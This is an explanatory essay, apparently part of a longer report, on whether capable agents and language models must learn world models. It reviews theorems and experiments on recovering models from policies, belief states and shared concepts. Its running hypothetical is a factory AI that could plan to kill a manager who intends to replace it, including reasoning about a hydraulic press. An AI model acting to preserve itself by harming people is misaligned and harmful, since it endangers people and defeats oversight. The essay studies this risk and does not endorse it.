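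Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns to handle long and varied tasks well has learned a model of its environment, even if its training was model-free, meaning that developers neither gave it a model nor explicitly taught it one. They suggest that developers could query a capable agent, extract the model implicit in its choices, and use that model to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

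### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound gives no information at n = 1, because it divides by zero. A second theorem in the same paper partly settles this case by showing that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can be perfect even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

Suppose the factory AI has two arms, and all that counts is whether the next bearing goes in. It picks the left arm. The left arm might work 70% of the time and the right one 40%, or the figures might be 90% and 10%. The two arms might also be equally good, so that either choice is perfect. The proof relies on this last possibility. Any choices the agent makes are perfect in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world the probability of any result could be anything from 0 to 1.

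Neither theorem covers goals with one sub-goal and no deadline, such as "eventually reach one of these states". An agent with a stored table of shortest routes can handle those goals in a world where actions have fixed results. The main theorem requires goals with several parts because only those goals make the agent weigh one uncertain course of action against another.

### A test on agents that broke the rules

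Real agents rarely meet a guarantee that covers every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which at most 5 states could follow any given action. They then trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The agents failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so the worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

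They could still recover models from the agents' choices, using a simplified version of the betting tasks. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Deeper goals barely helped, with an error of 0.031 at depth 600. The fall in the error is better evidence than its final size, because most transitions in this world have a probability of zero, and an observer who guessed zero for every transition would have an average error of only 0.05.

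These agents were also model-based, meaning that each had built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The observer's algorithm used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore supports the claim that observers can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

### When the world changes

The 2025 theorem is about an agent given different goals in a fixed environment, while an earlier theorem is about an agent whose environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its regret stays low across a wide enough range of changes to its environment. A causal model specifies which things affect which, so an agent can use it to predict what happens when somebody changes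 one of them from outside.

Suppose a machine in the factory vibrates whenever it is hot. Heat might be loosening its parts, or the vibration might be causing friction that heats it. As long as nobody alters the machine, the factory AI can plan perfectly without knowing which explanation is true. Then an engineer fits a fan that keeps the machine cool. If heat causes the vibration, the vibration will stop and the machine can keep running. If vibration causes the heat, the vibration will continue to damage the machine and the AI should shut it down. An AI that makes the right decision after this and similar changes must have the direction of cause and effect right.

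When two things change at the same moment, as heat and vibration might, the transition probabilities are consistent with either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

The 2024 theorem has two restrictions. The agent receives a description of each change, so it does not have to discover it, and the agent's decision cannot affect the other things that determine success. In 2025, Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to decisions that can affect those things.

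A manager's death is a change to the factory AI's environment. If the AI would keep performing well when key people died, left or fell ill, it must encode what depends on those people. The theorem implies this only for things that affect the AI's performance.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

Many real agents choose partly at random, and few observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to both cases.

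An agent that tosses a coin to choose a button wins half of its bets whatever the true probability is. Since no agent can win more than all of them, the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and the observer looks at which button the agent presses more often. If N is the number of tries, the error is at most

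√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ]

In the paper, n is the number of tries, which corresponds to a goal depth of 2n + 1. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Tries | Goal depth | Bound in Richens and colleagues | Bound in Cifuentes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.317 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.069 |

Randomising lets an agent get by with somewhat vaguer knowledge, but it can't avoid learning about its world altogether.

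Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. A bet on "at most six successes in ten" covers hundreds of sequences of results, while the simpler bets have the agent choose between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. With the robot arm, the chance of three successes in a row is 34%, of one failure 30%, and of four successes in a row 24%. A perfect agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. Those two choices show that the arm's reliability is between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-try bets gave.

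The result about partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can wander at random until it has taken the right action in the right state ten times, and it may never notice that it has succeeded. Its only real decision is the bet it makes at the start, and a policy that gets those bets right must reflect the true probabilities.

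Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. An agent that always observes the same thing could then be perfect without any knowledge of what lies behind it. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result fail, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

If all the factory AI's instructions concern badge swipes and sensor readings, it could carry them all out with a policy that reflects people only as far as they affect later swipes and readings. Its policy has to reflect more about people than that if its instructions concern where the manager really is.

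### Good performance on average

The 2025 theorem requires the agent to perform tolerably on every bet. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low regret on average and allows the agent to randomise.

The argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's chance of winning. At k = 5, pressing green wins 15% of the time and the best choice wins 85%, so an agent that always pressed green would have a regret of about 0.82. If its regret on that bet is only 0.1, it can press green at most about 12% of the time. At k = 6 the odds are closer and a wrong bet matters less, so the same regret allows the agent to press the wrong button about 22% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore choose correctly most of the time wherever the odds are clear, and the observer can add up its choices across all values of k to estimate the probability.

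This weaker requirement gives a weaker guarantee. The bound on the average error includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and extra tries don't shrink that term. (In this paper, as in Cifuentes, n counts tries.) Nayebi cites two further extensions from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues, which recover models in fully observed worlds.

Nayebi then places the recovered model in Pearl's causal hierarchy. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the model reaches the interventional level, meaning it gives the probability of each next state under do(a). It is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions, but an AI would not need those answers to plan a death.

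### What memory has to hold

An agent that can't see everything has to remember things. John Wentworth argued that a perfect agent's memory must distinguish any evidence that could matter to a later task. Nayebi proves a version of this for agents that make mistakes.

The AI in the earlier example read on Monday that the manager was in and on Tuesday that she was away. Suppose it sees the same closed office door on both mornings and has to bet on whether anybody will answer if it calls. The chance of an answer is 90% on Monday and 10% on Tuesday, but if the AI's memory is the same on both mornings, it will bet the same way both times. Betting on an answer is right on Monday, but on Tuesday it wins only 10% of the time when the other bet would win 90%, a regret of 0.89. The average regret over the two mornings is 0.44, and the AI can't lower it by betting the other way or tossing a coin. An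 AI whose average regret is below 0.44 must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two mornings.

Bets like this reveal only whether the AI's policy treats an answer as more than 50% likely. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the probability itself by having the AI choose between that bet and a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that might be in any of several environments and never learns directly which one it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same point. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must differ between them when it reaches that point. Here "nearly" means that the agent falls short of the best possible result by less than half the expected loss from a wrong action at that point, adjusted for how likely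 the agent is to get there and how late it does.

They tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent must reach either the upper or lower end. In half the cases, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. An agent that guessed at the fork and kept going would succeed 50% of the time.

A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time. The theorem explains why it could not beat 50%. Yamin and colleagues attribute the rest of the shortfall to conflicting signals in training, which left the agent indecisive at the fork. Three networks with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. A memoryless network that received the answer directly always succeeded, but one with memory that also received the answer succeeded only 78% of the time, so a lack of information cannot explain all the failures.

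The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from a network's internal activity, to detect whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance, since the agent had no evidence yet. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory and 50% of the time for the network without it.

A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that an observer can decode from an agent's memory what each action would do next, if the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a rich set of test goals. Those goals are chosen so that their values are predictions about the next state, so much of the conclusion is already in the assumption. In ForkWorld, a second small network predicted the next state at the fork from the agent's memory and chosen action. Its error was 17% for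 one of the agents with memory, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. For the memoryless agent, it did no better than guessing.

### What this leaves open about people and death

The maintenance robot's task involves a person, so an agent that handles many such tasks well must encode how likely it is to find an engineer and what happens after it reports a fault. If one manager approves overtime and another always refuses it, an AI that schedules well under both must remember something that distinguishes the two situations. To that extent, the theorems support the view that an AI able to work among people on long tasks would have information about them. But its memory might record only that requests to a certain address fail, without representing the person who reads and refuses them.

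Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The observer computes the model from the agent's answers, and the agent itself may never compute it. An AI that looked up the right response to every possible instruction in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem. It could respond well to every instruction that involved the manager without ever comparing a future in which she lives with one in which she dies. Researchers who probe networks for world models are trying to find out whether training produces this kind of system or one that plans with a world model.

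The agent can also miss unlikely outcomes. Suppose a certain shift pattern leads to a fatal accident once in every thousand times the AI uses it. For fewer than 693 tries, no accidents is the likelier result, so a perfect agent makes the same bets as an agent for which accidents are impossible. An observer needs goals of depth 1,387 to distinguish the two agents by such bets. This limit applies to outcomes that are improbable given the action. A hydraulic press that closes on a person almost certainly kills them. If an agent had to perform well on goals that involved this, the theorem would require it to have an accurate model of that outcome, however rarely it happens.

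But most of an AI's tasks would not involve it. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that none of its goals depend on. The factory AI may need to know that a manager has stopped answering, but perhaps none of its tasks depends on whether she has died, resigned or gone on a long holiday. It could then encode that her absence ends her objections without encoding that her death would make her absent.

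A guarantee about only the average error makes the gap wider. If ten of a world's 2,000 transitions involve somebody's death, an agent could be completely wrong about all ten and add only 0.005 to its average error. But an AI whose ordinary duties include stopping machines when people get too close, or running the site's emergency line, can't do its job well without information about what injures and kills people.

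Richens and colleagues assume that some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. They don't discuss death, but no sequence of actions leads from a state in which the manager is dead back to one in which she is alive, so their theorem doesn't cover a world that includes her death as a distinct state. The proof also fails for such a world, because the agent could not return to the starting state and try again. The theorem would still apply to a coarser description that recorded only whether the factory had a manager, since the company can hire another.

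Some of the newer results do not assume that every state leads to every other, including those of Yamin and colleagues and Nayebi's results on partly observed worlds. Nayebi's results on those worlds use a single bet from a single situation instead of repeated tries. Results without this assumption could cover an irreversible event such as a death, but only if the outcome of some of the AI's tasks depended on it. An AI trained on human writing could learn about death without any such task.

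## How an AI trained on human data learns about people and causes

The theorems about capable agents imply that an AI has information about people only where its tasks depend on them. In pretraining, a language model's one task is to predict the next piece of text, and much of the text it trains on is about what people did, wanted and believed, or how they died. Many researchers expect that learning to predict text well is enough to teach a network what people are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that predicting the next piece well means understanding the reality that produced it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes his remark and calls the intuition natural but not formal.

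### What a wrong guess costs

During training, a network gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Real systems often predict parts of words, but whole words are easier to follow.) The prediction loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that did come next:

loss = −log₂ P(next word | all the words before it)

If the network gives the right word a probability of 90%, its loss is about 0.15 bits. At 50% the loss is 1 bit, and at 10% it is about 3.3 bits. Training adjusts the network to lower its average loss over a huge body of text.

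A short passage might read, "The manager puts a contract in her drawer and goes to lunch. While she is out, her deputy moves it to the safe. When she comes back for the contract, she opens the…" The next word is "drawer", because she thinks the contract is there. If she instead watches through a glass door as her deputy moves the contract, the next word is "safe".

Suppose the two versions are equally common, and a network gives 90% to whichever place it favours and 10% to the other.

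| What the network keeps track of | Loss if she did not see the move | Loss if she saw it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the contract was at first | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1.74 |
| Where the contract is now | 3.32 | 0.15 | 1.74 |
| Only that the story mentions both places (50% each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Where the manager thinks it is | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A network that treats the two versions alike can't average less than 1 bit, however it divides the probability. Keeping track of the manager's belief saves 0.85 bits on that one word, or about 0.025 bits a word over the whole passage. The saving is tiny, and a network could get it more simply by learning that "watches" makes "safe" more likely.

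### One feature for many passages

A rule that relies on particular words works for this story but not for the next one. The deputy might phone the manager to tell her about the move, or the manager might be in the room but asleep. The network would need a new rule for each variation, whereas a record of what the manager knows would work in all of them. That record would also help it predict later words, such as those about whether she is surprised or accuses her deputy of theft.

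The same reasoning applies to death. Once a character has died, she says nothing more, other people start to use the past tense about her, and somebody may read her will. A single feature that tracks whether a person is dead helps a network predict a huge number of words, including words about people who weren't in its training data, and training strengthens the feature with each passage where it helps. Learning these facts separately for every name would require plenty of text about each one and a lot of storage.

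Learning to predict tends to give a network concepts, but doesn't guarantee it. If a feature helps only rarely, the network may reduce its loss more by using its capacity for something else.

### Beliefs about hidden states

The manager's knowledge is a hidden cause, because it affects which words come next but the text may never state it. Shai and colleagues studied how a network handles hidden causes in a setting simple enough for them to calculate the right answer.

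One of their examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and then starts again. Somebody who begins reading at a random point doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. The step is the machine's hidden state, and the probabilities the reader gives to the three steps are a belief state. If the reader sees a 1, there is a two-thirds chance that it was the fixed 1 and a one-third chance that it was the coin toss. If another 1 follows, the second must have been the coin toss, so the next digit is certain to be 0. In general, when a reader with beliefs b sees a symbol x, the new belief that the machine is in state j is

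b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) × P(the machine prints x and moves to j | it was in i)

where "∝" means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next digit. After reading either 01 or 10, the reader should think 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 if the reader saw 01, and has a 75% chance of being 1 if the reader saw 10. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state generally as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past would.

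Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from machines of this kind. For one machine with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's internal activity by fitting a simple linear map, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input. In another machine, many different belief states gave the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched those between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched those between the next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The networks were trained only to predict the next symbol, but their internal activity also contained information about the hidden state and the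 more distant future.

These networks were trained only on one machine's output, which is very different from training on internet text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six publicly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state machines. The researchers had designed 30 of the machines for the study, so their output was probably not in the models' training data. Probes recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the machine. When the researchers replaced a model's internal belief state with one that a different sequence would have produced, the model's predictions shifted to match it, but substituting a random belief state had no such effect.

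The evidence is good, but Balcells and colleagues describe its limits. They chose machines that language models were likely to predict well, and a linear probe can sometimes find structure that a network does not really encode. It is also unclear whether the models use the part of the belief about the more distant future.

### Separate beliefs about separate people

If each of five characters in a story could be in any of three hidden states, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A belief about all five characters together would need 242 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. If the characters' states are independent, two numbers for each character are enough, or 10 in total.

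Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) trained transformers on a single stream of symbols produced by five independent processes. Nothing in the data showed that there were five. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity fell to about 10, although the network had room for more. Transformers first represented each process separately, even where this made their predictions slightly worse, and only later added the extra dimensions. This supports the claim that a network tends to learn a reusable part once.

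People in a story also affect one another. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the behaviour of simple artificial agents, each of which responded to what another had just done. The networks represented a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though this did not work for every process they tried. With five agents, a joint belief could need up to 59,048 dimensions, while separate beliefs needed only 40. The networks' internal activity closely matched the separate beliefs.

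Two of their results complicate the comparison with people. They prove that any process with two streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other, so a network might represent a pump and a valve separately in the same way as a manager and her deputy. They also found that hiding one agent's actions can mix the beliefs together. In their test, this raised the number of dimensions the correct beliefs needed from 8 to about 22. Writing leaves out most of what people do, so the neat separation in these experiments may be harder to achieve with real text.

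An author's beliefs also affect the words of a text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of claims, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it which type wrote each one. By the fifth symbol of a new article, he could read the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type, the network wrote like that type 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate versions of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who wrote a text and the people in it. He adds that the toy network as a whole has no consistent beliefs of its own.

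Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, also examined how larger models handle a story like the one about the contract. In their stories, two people each fill a container with a drink. They found that the model labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance. To answer a question, it uses the labels for the person and the container to find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to find the word. In one test, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The researchers copied in the internal label from another story, where the right answer was the first drink, "tea". The model then answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, which showed that they had copied a label and not the word "tea". If one person in the story can see the other, the model uses a further label to update the first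 person's beliefs with what the second person did.

This is a general method for keeping track of who knows what, at least in short stories with a fixed form. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two smaller models in which probes could read a character's belief and the true situation separately. Neither result shows how well such models understand people in ordinary life. Some critics also deny that text alone can give words any meaning.

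### Why different systems might learn the same concept

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same concepts that people normally use. If he is right, a network that learns something useful about people is unlikely to divide up the world differently from us. He starts by observing that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away from it. The manager's body contains a vast number of atoms, but only a few facts about her, such as whether she is alive and what she wants to buy, affect a steel supplier a hundred miles away. Wentworth thinks the concepts people normally use are small summaries like these.

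If he is right, the difference between a living person and a dead one is a good candidate for a shared concept. A death affects the supplier, the payroll office and the manager's family, so representing that difference would be useful to a system that learned from any of them.

Wentworth's hypothesis includes both a claim that many systems learn similar concepts and a mathematical account of what those concepts are. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his work by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the two. The claim could be true even if the mathematics is wrong. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a more limited result in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two ideal learners who make the same predictions about the same environment but explain them with different hidden variables, and they give conditions that guarantee one learner's variables can be translated into the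 other's. The theorem does not establish whether the concept of a person meets those conditions.

One reason for doubt is that a good summary depends on its purpose. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) gives the example of modeling a mass on a frictionless plane, where the model leaves out the atoms because they don't matter to the physicist's questions. A scheduler that only needs to know how many people are on the factory floor doesn't need to know their plans. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* also objected that several different concepts might all be useful, as competing schools of scientists seem to show. The objection is weaker for a language model, which has to answer nearly every kind of question that people ask about each other.

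*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a similar prediction from measurements of trained networks. It proposes that networks with different training data and goals are converging on the same statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. Photographs and captions both come from the same world, so a network that learns from photographs and one that learns from captions should end up with similar information about it. The paper also argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general systems have less room to differ.

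To test this, the researchers took pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the other pictures that a vision network treated as most similar and the other captions that a language model treated as most similar, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The better the language model was at predicting text, the larger the overlap. The researchers acknowledge an important limit, since different senses can carry different information. For example, touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

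Later tests have weakened the evidence considerably. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that the original comparison used only 1,024 pairs. In a set that small, the pictures most like a photograph of a nurse might be any pictures of people in hospitals, so the lists can overlap even if the networks agree only on broad categories. With more pairs, the overlap falls sharply unless the lists grow in proportion. Koepke and colleagues also find that the overlap no longer rises with ability among recent language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that ability and similarity are connected only under this measure. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question the measurements on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their challenge suggests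 that some of the apparent similarity comes from chance correlations, which can arise more easily in larger networks.

Other researchers accept that networks are becoming more alike but dispute the reason. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects the explanation that networks are converging on an underlying reality, partly because the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation that networks could converge on. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models and concludes that non-language models are moving towards the structure of language. If this is correct, there is less reason to think that any intelligent system would discover our concept of a person, but more reason to think that a system trained on human language would learn it from us.

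What remains is probably enough for the factory AI to distinguish people from machines, because that distinction is as broad as the ones the disputed tests measure. The evidence for a concept shared in finer detail is much weaker.

### Where an AI's concept could differ from ours

Suppose the manager has a stroke and falls into a coma. Most people would say she is still alive, is still the same person and might recover. But in almost everything people write, living people also speak, move and answer questions. A network could therefore predict most text well with a concept that counted people as alive only while they responded to others.

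If one passage in 10,000 revealed the difference, and the cruder concept added 3 bits to the loss on that passage, the average loss would rise by only 0.0003 bits per passage. Training would therefore do little to correct the concept. A language model has an advantage because it also reads medical textbooks and court judgments about patients in comas, so it would probably learn this exception. It would have less evidence about a mind copied into a computer, because nobody has made one and people disagree about whether deleting it would be killing.

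A language model also has to predict how people use the word "alive", so it would need some version of our concept, even if it made its own plans with a different one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers a much more extreme failure, in which an AI's internal concepts are so foreign that it could not faithfully represent ours. Nobody could then reliably tell the AI to do what they meant.

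But the AI would not need our concept of death to see a use for killing. The factory AI needs to know whether the manager can still stop its plans, and for that purpose a coma and a death might be equivalent while the coma lasts. An AI that confused the two would make a serious moral mistake but would still predict quite accurately what she would do next week. A mismatch between its concept and ours is therefore a bigger problem for people trying to forbid an AI to kill than for an AI working out whether a death would help.

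### How a system could learn what its actions do

A network that predicts stories learns by what Pearl calls seeing, but planning a death requires knowledge about what he calls doing, meaning the effects of actions. An AI could get this knowledge in at least three ways.

An AI could learn about causes by reading about other people's actions. When a technician replaces a fuse and records in the repair log that the motor then started, that entry is a report of an intervention, and so is the published result of a medical trial. The network only observes the reports, but the people who wrote them did the experiments. Such reports cover many actions that no AI could safely try, including most ways of killing somebody.

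The reports can also mislead, because people choose what to write down. Suppose a repair works 40 times in 100, and technicians record every success but only one failure in five. The log will contain 40 successes and 12 failures, so a network that did not correct for the missing failures would estimate that the repair works 77% of the time. The log also doesn't show what a particular AI's own commands do in a particular factory.

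A system can also learn from text how to run experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argue that a system trained only on recordings of what others did can learn a strategy for finding causes. For example, the recordings might show technicians investigating a noise by switching off one machine at a time until the noise stops, then repairing that machine. The noise comes from a pump in one recording and a fan in another. A network that learned the general procedure could use it to discover that a compressor was making the noise, even if no recording had shown a faulty compressor.

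Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations in words helped systems learn such strategies. They do not claim that watching is as good as acting, and they leave open whether the result would hold in more complex environments. The strategies also work only if the system can experiment and undo the results, as it can after switching off a machine but not after killing somebody.

Reinforcement learning gives a system experience of its own actions. If the factory AI changes the speed of a conveyor and output rises, it has evidence of what its command did, which no manual could provide. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems trained this way to develop more reliable causal strategies than those that only observe.

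Even so, acting does not automatically reveal causes. If the AI slows the conveyor whenever bearings are scarce, slowing it will look more harmful than it is, just as ambulances looked deadly. Reinforcement learning can also produce a successful habit without teaching the AI why it works, and it gives no direct evidence about actions the AI has never tried. An AI that practised killing characters in a simulation would learn the simulation's rules, and in the simulation the characters might return a minute later and the police might never come.

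Each source can fill gaps in the others. Accident reports describe what a hydraulic press does to a person, and the factory AI learns from ordinary work which of its commands closes the press. If the AI connected the two, it could predict the result of closing the press on somebody without having done it.

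## The case that competence needs no world model

Sceptics who doubt that capable systems learn models of the world make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that intelligent action doesn't require a world model, and the other is that language models lack one. Someone who holds only the second view may still expect a later kind of AI to know exactly what a person's death would change.

### Brooks's robots

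The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for the broader claim in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". At the time, most robots turned their sensor readings into a detailed description of their surroundings, worked out a plan from the description and only then moved. Brooks thought that, for simple kinds of intelligence, such descriptions got in the way and it was better to "use the world as its own model". A robot can use its sensors to check whether a door is open, whereas a stored record may be out of date.

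Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving around and reacting are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move and react.

His first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. It treated each echo as a push away from the object that caused it, four times as strong at half the distance, and turned the robot in the direction of the total push. If something appeared directly ahead, another part of the layer stopped the wheels. With only this layer running, Allen sat still in an empty room and moved away when somebody walked up to it.

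The second layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, it picked a random heading, added that to the pushes from nearby objects and used the sum to override the lower layer's choice of direction. The third layer looked for a distant open space and steered towards it, while the lower layers avoided obstacles. No part of Allen held a complete picture of the room, and no central part chose between the layers. Brooks thought that only an observer would credit the robot with a central plan.

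Another of his group's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. But Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly.

### Vehicles and evolved agents

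The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already described even simpler machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One imaginary vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If a lamp ahead and to the left gives readings of 8 on the left sensor and 5 on the right, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swings towards the lamp. It speeds up as it gets closer and finally hits the lamp. An onlooker might conclude that the vehicle hates the lamp. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away and looks frightened.

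In a simulation Randall Beer published in 2003, circles and diamonds fall towards an agent that can slide left and right, which has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Beer evolved the agent's control system instead of designing it by hand. He started with small random neural networks, kept the ones that did best and varied them over many generations. The evolved agent moves under an object and sweeps back and forth, then gradually settles beneath a circle or slides away from a diamond. Beer could not locate the decision in one moment or one part of the network, because it came from the agent's movements and its internal activity together.

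Virgo and colleagues include Braitenberg's and Beer's machines among their examples of systems that seem to manage without models. Their theorem lets an observer attribute beliefs to such systems, but only because it allows the beliefs to be trivial.

### Things that are absent or still to come

All these machines do a few fixed tasks, and the world in front of them supplies most of the information they need. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) asks what makes it possible to do a task by reacting alone. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. The shapes of the pieces show which one fits, and a correct move never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't have to look ahead.

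Kirsh doubts a claim he attributes to Brooks and his colleagues, that 97% of human activity works in a similar way. Making tea for guests requires attention to how many people are in another room. A robot hand tuned to the red streak on a drink can may be no use for picking up a coffee cup. Kirsh lists several kinds of task for which reacting isn't enough, including those that involve predicting other people or taking precautions against a danger the agent cannot yet sense. He adds that reacting is safe only where mistakes are reversible.

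The factory manager's plan to replace the AI has all three features. The replacement is weeks away, it depends on what she decides, and the AI can't undo it. A layered AI could respond to a cue such as the word "replace" in an email, but only if a designer or past experience had connected the cue to a response.

Reflexes can kill. A spider bites when its web shakes, because spiders that did so left more offspring. Training in simulation could give an AI a similar reflex without giving it any idea that a particular death would help it ship more gearboxes.

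Philosophers call thinking about absent or abstract things "representation-hungry", a term from Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio. The challenge for Brooks's side is to explain such thinking without internal representations. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, accepts that earlier answers failed to convince the other side and tries to defuse the challenge instead. Other philosophers reply that nobody has shown an account without representations must fail. Still, the existing demonstrations involve tasks far simpler than planning a killing.

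But Kirsh's argument doesn't prove that an agent needs a detailed simulation of the world. He argues that concepts are necessary, and points out that people often use them to recall a similar case or follow advice without consulting an elaborate model. The factory AI might remember a crime novel in which an heir kills a relative who is about to change her will, and apply the idea to the manager. It would still be predicting what its action would achieve, so it would have a world model in the broad sense, though perhaps a poor one.

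Brooks's position was also more moderate than his title. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he proposed eight levels of competence. The lowest three match Allen's layers, and the higher ones include building a map, making plans to change the world and reasoning about how objects behave. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later reply to critics, in which he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". He objected to complete descriptions and explicit representations of goals.

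The history of household robots fits this moderate version. In 2002, iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that covered a floor well enough without a map. In 2015 the company released a Roomba that built a map, which let it clean in orderly rows and return to where it had stopped. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is a more general answer to Brooks, but it applies only to agents that succeed at long and varied tasks.

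### The octopus

The second claim concerns language models. Its most famous illustration is a thought experiment in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. However, it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects.

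The lonely octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk easily. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus can't build one, but it can reply that the idea is great, as B often did. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent anything useful, and A discovers the deception if she survives. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language, the words without what they refer to, cannot learn what the words mean.

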